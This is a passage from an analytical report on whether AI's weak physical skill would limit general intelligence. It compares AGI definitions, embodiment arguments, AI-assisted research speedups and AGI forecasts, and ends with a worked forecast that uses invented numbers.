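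The other reading is that physical skill needs something that this kind of training lacks. AgiBot's 30,000 hours are nearly twice as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the policy failed at more than half of its tasks. Some of them would be hard for a four-year-old too, but she also learned to walk, talk and recognise her family in that time. She can feel an object slip, but Huang and colleagues gave their models no touch data. She also chooses what to try next and learns from the result, while the policies mostly imitated recordings of someone else's movements and GPT-6 Astra retained nothing between attempts. None of these systems therefore tests embodied learning in the full sense or can show how well it would work.

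For the same reason, the results only weakly support the view that learning from text is what limits machines. Robot policies trained on thousands of hours of movement still have difficulty with plugs, cloth and long tasks. On RoboDojo, the best public policy did slightly worse overall than a general-purpose model without demonstrations.

It would be useful to have people steer the same robots under the same conditions as the language models, with the same cameras, no touch and a long pause after each movement. If people could insert the plug, the models would be missing a skill that people have. If they also failed, the sensors and the delay would explain much of the models' failure. People can already demonstrate putting a peg in a hole by remote control, as they did for Liu and colleagues, but they react immediately to what they see.

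For ordinary household tasks with loose tolerances, the first reading fits the evidence better, and the gap looks like a delay. For tight fits and delicate contact, collecting more demonstrations alone seems to reach a practical ceiling, and improvements so far have come from better cameras, clearer demonstrations and more chances to correct mistakes. The two readings overlap, because a better method is partly one that needs less data. If a new design learned as much from one hour of data as current designs learn from ten, the 75 million hours would fall to 7.5 million, which the same ten thousand robots could record in about a month.

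## Would a lasting gap in physical skill cap general intelligence?

Suppose that in 2040 a model can do any desk job, from tax law to chip design, but the robots it controls still fumble plugs and spill water. Some researchers would call this model AGI and others would not, even if they agreed on what it could do.

### Which definitions count physical skill

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and found that most definitions cover only cognitive (non-physical) tasks, a limit they also adopted. A system reaches their "Competent AGI" level when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks. They think physical ability would make a system more general but that AGI doesn't require it, so a model that met this standard without physical skills would qualify.

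In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues left out these physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

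Their definition does count physical understanding. One sample question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and other items test visual reasoning and memory for places. GPT-5 got only 4 of the 10 points for visual processing. It got none for storing new long-term memories, so a model that can't learn after its release would fall short of AGI by this definition, however good its physical skills were. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether a model has to show these abilities unprompted.

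Google DeepMind, where Morris and her colleagues wrote their paper, has since become less strict about excluding physical skills. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. One of them, generation, covers the ability to produce text, speech and actions, including motor control. (They leave touch for a later version.) They say that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. But they don't fix how to combine the scores within a faculty, so a model with poor motor control could pass or fail depending on the method. If a model were at the 95th percentile of people on five equally weighted kinds of output and at the 5th on motor control, its average would be 80, well above the human median of 50.

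OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is manual, but a system that can't do it could still qualify, because the definition only requires "most". Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests the company did not have robots in mind.

The coffee test, which Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak proposed in 2010, is at the other end. To pass, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend a demanding version of this test. They say that no agreed test for AGI exists, so recognition will depend on what persuades people, and that most careful researchers won't be persuaded until a system has operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long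 time. They may be right about what would persuade researchers, but that can be more than general intelligence requires. A long spell of good work in a kitchen would be impressive evidence of intelligence, but a paralysed person can be generally intelligent without being able to provide it.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun rejects the term AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that they seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player in history, is poor at the game by the standard of an ordinary computer program. LeCun made the same point to Manyika with a $30 gadget that beats its owner.

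Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose a learner has to guess the answers to two new yes-or-no questions, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Whatever rule it uses, it will get one right on average. A method can do better only if its assumptions fit the problems it is used on.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides have a point, but the theorem does little to settle the disagreement, because it averages over all possible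 problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern. The problems people want AI to solve have a lot in common, and a learner can be good at a very wide range of them.

If human intelligence is specialised, a machine that can't pour water lacks one of our specialities, but that doesn't mean it lacks generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, prefer the goal of a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. A model that can do only desk work would fall short of that goal, since plumbing and other physical work is important. They also criticise Hassabis's definition of AGI for apparently leaving out physical tasks such as walking.

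| Standard | What it covers | Would the desk-bound model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities, without touch or movement | Yes, if it can store new memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, one of which includes motor control | Depends on how the scores are combined |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Probably |
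| Tan and Jaiswal | Everyday tasks in the real world, over a long period | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning anything important that people can do | No |

### Does weak physical understanding limit thinking?

We can't settle by definition whether the desk-bound model would be a good scientist, because that is a causal question. Morris and colleagues leave it open. They exclude physical tasks, but allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks depend on. If so, a model that lacked physical skill would also do worse on those cognitive tasks, and the desk-bound model I have described would not exist.

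Tan and Jaiswal think this is likely for planning. A system can't plan a feasible route, they argue, unless it knows what makes a route feasible, such as the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. Take a wardrobe 2.10 metres tall and 0.60 metres deep, in a room with a ceiling at 2.15 metres. It fits when it stands upright. But if someone assembles it lying on its back and then tips it up, the diagonal has to clear the ceiling, and that is

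√(2.10² + 0.60²) ≈ 2.18 metres.

People who have built a wardrobe flat on the floor, then found its diagonal too long to stand it up under the ceiling, don't do it again. A model that has never lifted anything can calculate the diagonal instantly, but only if it identifies the diagonal as relevant. Identifying the deciding calculation was also the models' main difficulty with the chain reactions in DominoBench, where their scores rose steeply once they had it. Their weakness in planning may therefore be a failure to identify what matters, which can be learned through practice with real objects or by reading about other people's mistakes.

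LeCun argues that a scientific theory works like a world model. A scientist imagines an intervention, predicts the result and then checks it, and a system that can't predict the results of actions can't do this. The poor physical intuition behind a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures in FrontierPhysics fits his account. However, human physical intuition comes from handling everyday objects at ordinary speeds, and nobody has that kind of experience with proteins or electrons. LeCun himself says that the AI models that work well for proteins are specialised ones. Those models learned from measurements, without a body. I expect weak physical understanding to hold back the design of tools, machines and laboratory experiments the most, and to matter little in mathematics or in sciences whose objects are far too small or large to handle.

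In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the lawyer Bakshi (2026) lists embodiment as one of 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on any one does not bring progress on the others. The evidence on embodiment comes mainly from people. Human concepts seem to draw on bodily experience, as when we speak of "grasping" an idea. The neurologist Antonio Damasio also described patients who had lost access to certain bodily signals and consistently made bad decisions, though they could still reason logically.

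Bakshi concludes that a body supplies some cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. But Bakshi says the stronger claim, that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence".

The second half of this verdict seems right to me. Damasio's patients show that human decisions rely on signals from the body, but a machine might weigh its options in some other way. The first half is less secure than it sounds. People get a structure from their bodies, but a model might still get a usable substitute from text. People born blind use language and inference to learn a good part of what others learn by sight. Keeping embodiment on the list of constraints is also in tension with Bakshi's first criterion, that any general intelligence, human or not, would need it. If the evidence doesn't show that a body is necessary, embodiment shouldn't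 have met that criterion.

Bakshi also criticizes the order in which robots learn. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", whereas most robot policies start from a model trained on text and pictures and learn to move afterwards. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion. The order might matter, but testing that would require training the same system in both orders.

### Could language models build what replaces them?

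Even an absolute ceiling on training with text would limit only one method. People can't lift a ten-tonne beam, but they can design a crane that can. Similarly, a model that could never learn to pour might still help invent a way to train a system that could. LeCun seems to accept the general point. He thinks AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs that scaling won't supply, but he also told Manyika there was "no question" that machines will one day match people in all domains.

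One argument is that language models could supply the breakthroughs themselves, because inventing a learning method is mostly desk work: reading papers, having ideas, writing code and analysing results. Models are improving at these tasks quickly. With whatever help people give them, they only need to be good enough to find one better method, even if they work clumsily and inefficiently and are bad at other things. The system trained with that method can then take over. If this is right, the relevant ceiling is the one on AI research, and a ceiling on physical skill would matter only to the extent that it lowered that one.

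The usual reply is that experiments take time. Suppose that inventing a good method for robots would take people ten years, of which six go on thinking and programming and four on running robots and waiting for results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't bring it below four. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

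1 / ((1 − s) + s/k),

which is about 2.2 here. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A robot arm does not fold towels any faster because the model that planned the experiment is cleverer.

But the four years aren't fixed either. Better planning could make some of the experiments unnecessary, and a laboratory with a hundred robots can run many experiments at once if they don't depend on one another's results. Simulation can replace others if it accurately models what is being tested, which is difficult for cloth and tight-fitting plugs.

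A second reply is that research may not speed up anywhere near tenfold. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and choosing what to work on may remain a human job. LeCun expects that, for a long time, AI systems will work for people as doctoral students work for a supervisor. Recent models can complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, but the best of them succeeded in only about a quarter of attempts at physics research projects. If inventing a new learning method is more like the physics projects than the software tasks, people will still do much of the work for some time.

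I don't think anyone can say with confidence which it resembles. But sceptics who are sure that text-based training has a ceiling, and conclude that AGI must be far off, are assuming an answer.

### What forecasters were asked

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about AGI. Only the harder one involves a robot.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
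| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Other tests | A common-sense test on ambiguous pronouns; the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | A broad test of knowledge (MMLU); interview-level programming problems (APPS) |
| Learning | Explore a video game after less than 100 hours of play | None |
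| Physical task | None | Assemble a complex model car from instructions |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Range | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* is a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site. It requires a single unified system to do everything, so a language model and a separate, unconnected robot policy wouldn't count. The median forecasts date from the second half of 2026.

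The gap of three years and two months between the forecasts may reflect more than the difficulty of physical skill. The harder question also has a much harder conversation test, and the easier one requires that the system have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Almost any current model has probably read more than that, which could delay a positive answer for reasons unrelated to ability. The robotic task is also fairly lenient, because one successful demonstration is enough. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, summarizes an earlier analysis, from the time of GPT-4o and o3, that found models lagging on the robotic and programming parts. Of those two, the robotic part is probably now the main obstacle.

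The median Metaculus forecast for the harder question was June 2033 around the end of October 2025, and April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026. Within months, it then moved earlier by almost two and a half years. Evidently these forecasters don't expect the robotic task to remain unsolved for decades.

Experts appear more sceptical in surveys, though the surveys were about other questions. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported the views of 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question was only whether scaling would be enough, but people often cite the figure as if three-quarters of experts had said that AGI is far away or that language models are a dead end. Someone who expects a new idea to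 arrive next year, perhaps with a language model's help, could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon. There was also no reference to text or bodies in the question, and "current approaches" meant those of early 2025, before much of the progress described in this report.

A newer survey defines AGI precisely but has no question about scaling. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports on LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) surveyed in April and May 2026. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform the top 10 per cent of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median forecast for AGI was 2050.

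The panel ignored physical work, yet its date was nearly twenty years later than the forecast for the Metaculus question, which includes a robot. If physical skill were the main obstacle to AGI, the panel's date should be the earlier one. The difficulty of the criteria and the choice of forecasters must matter more. Beating top experts at nearly everything is far harder than passing four fixed tests. The panel may also be too cautious, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Lee's article is mainly about a third forecast, in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which consists of the words "AGI 2027", with no definition.

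### A worked forecast

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a belief in a ceiling should change a forecast. Suppose two people disagree about how well today's training methods can produce physical skill. The sceptic gives a 60 per cent chance to an absolute ceiling, 30 per cent to a practical ceiling and 10 per cent to only a delay. The optimist gives 10, 30 and 60 per cent to the same outcomes. They agree on everything else, including the chance of AGI by 2040 under each outcome.

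| | AGI with physical skill, if people must invent new methods alone | AGI with physical skill, if models help a lot | Desk-only AGI, if models help a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Practical ceiling | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Delay | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Sceptic's forecast** | **31%** | **56%** | **75%** |
| **Optimist's forecast** | **56%** | **71%** | **85%** |

Each forecast is an average weighted by the person's beliefs. For the sceptic in the first column it is

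0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 31%.

The chance under an absolute ceiling isn't zero even in the first column, because people might find another method by 2040. The numbers in the last column still differ between rows because weak physical understanding might make desk work somewhat worse. Someone who thinks it has no such effect would put the same number in all three rows of that column, since the ceiling would not affect that forecast.

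In the first column, the optimist and the sceptic are 25 percentage points apart. If models can help a lot with research, the difference shrinks to 15, because a ceiling on the old method matters less when a new one is easier to find. A sceptic who accepts that models will help gives 56 per cent, the same as an optimist who assumes no such help. The sceptic's forecast for desk-only AGI is also higher than either of the optimist's forecasts for AGI with physical skill. The match would not be exact with other numbers, but two people who disagree about ceilings can easily give the same date. Two people who agree about ceilings can also give dates decades apart if only one of them requires AGI to have physical skills, such as making coffee.
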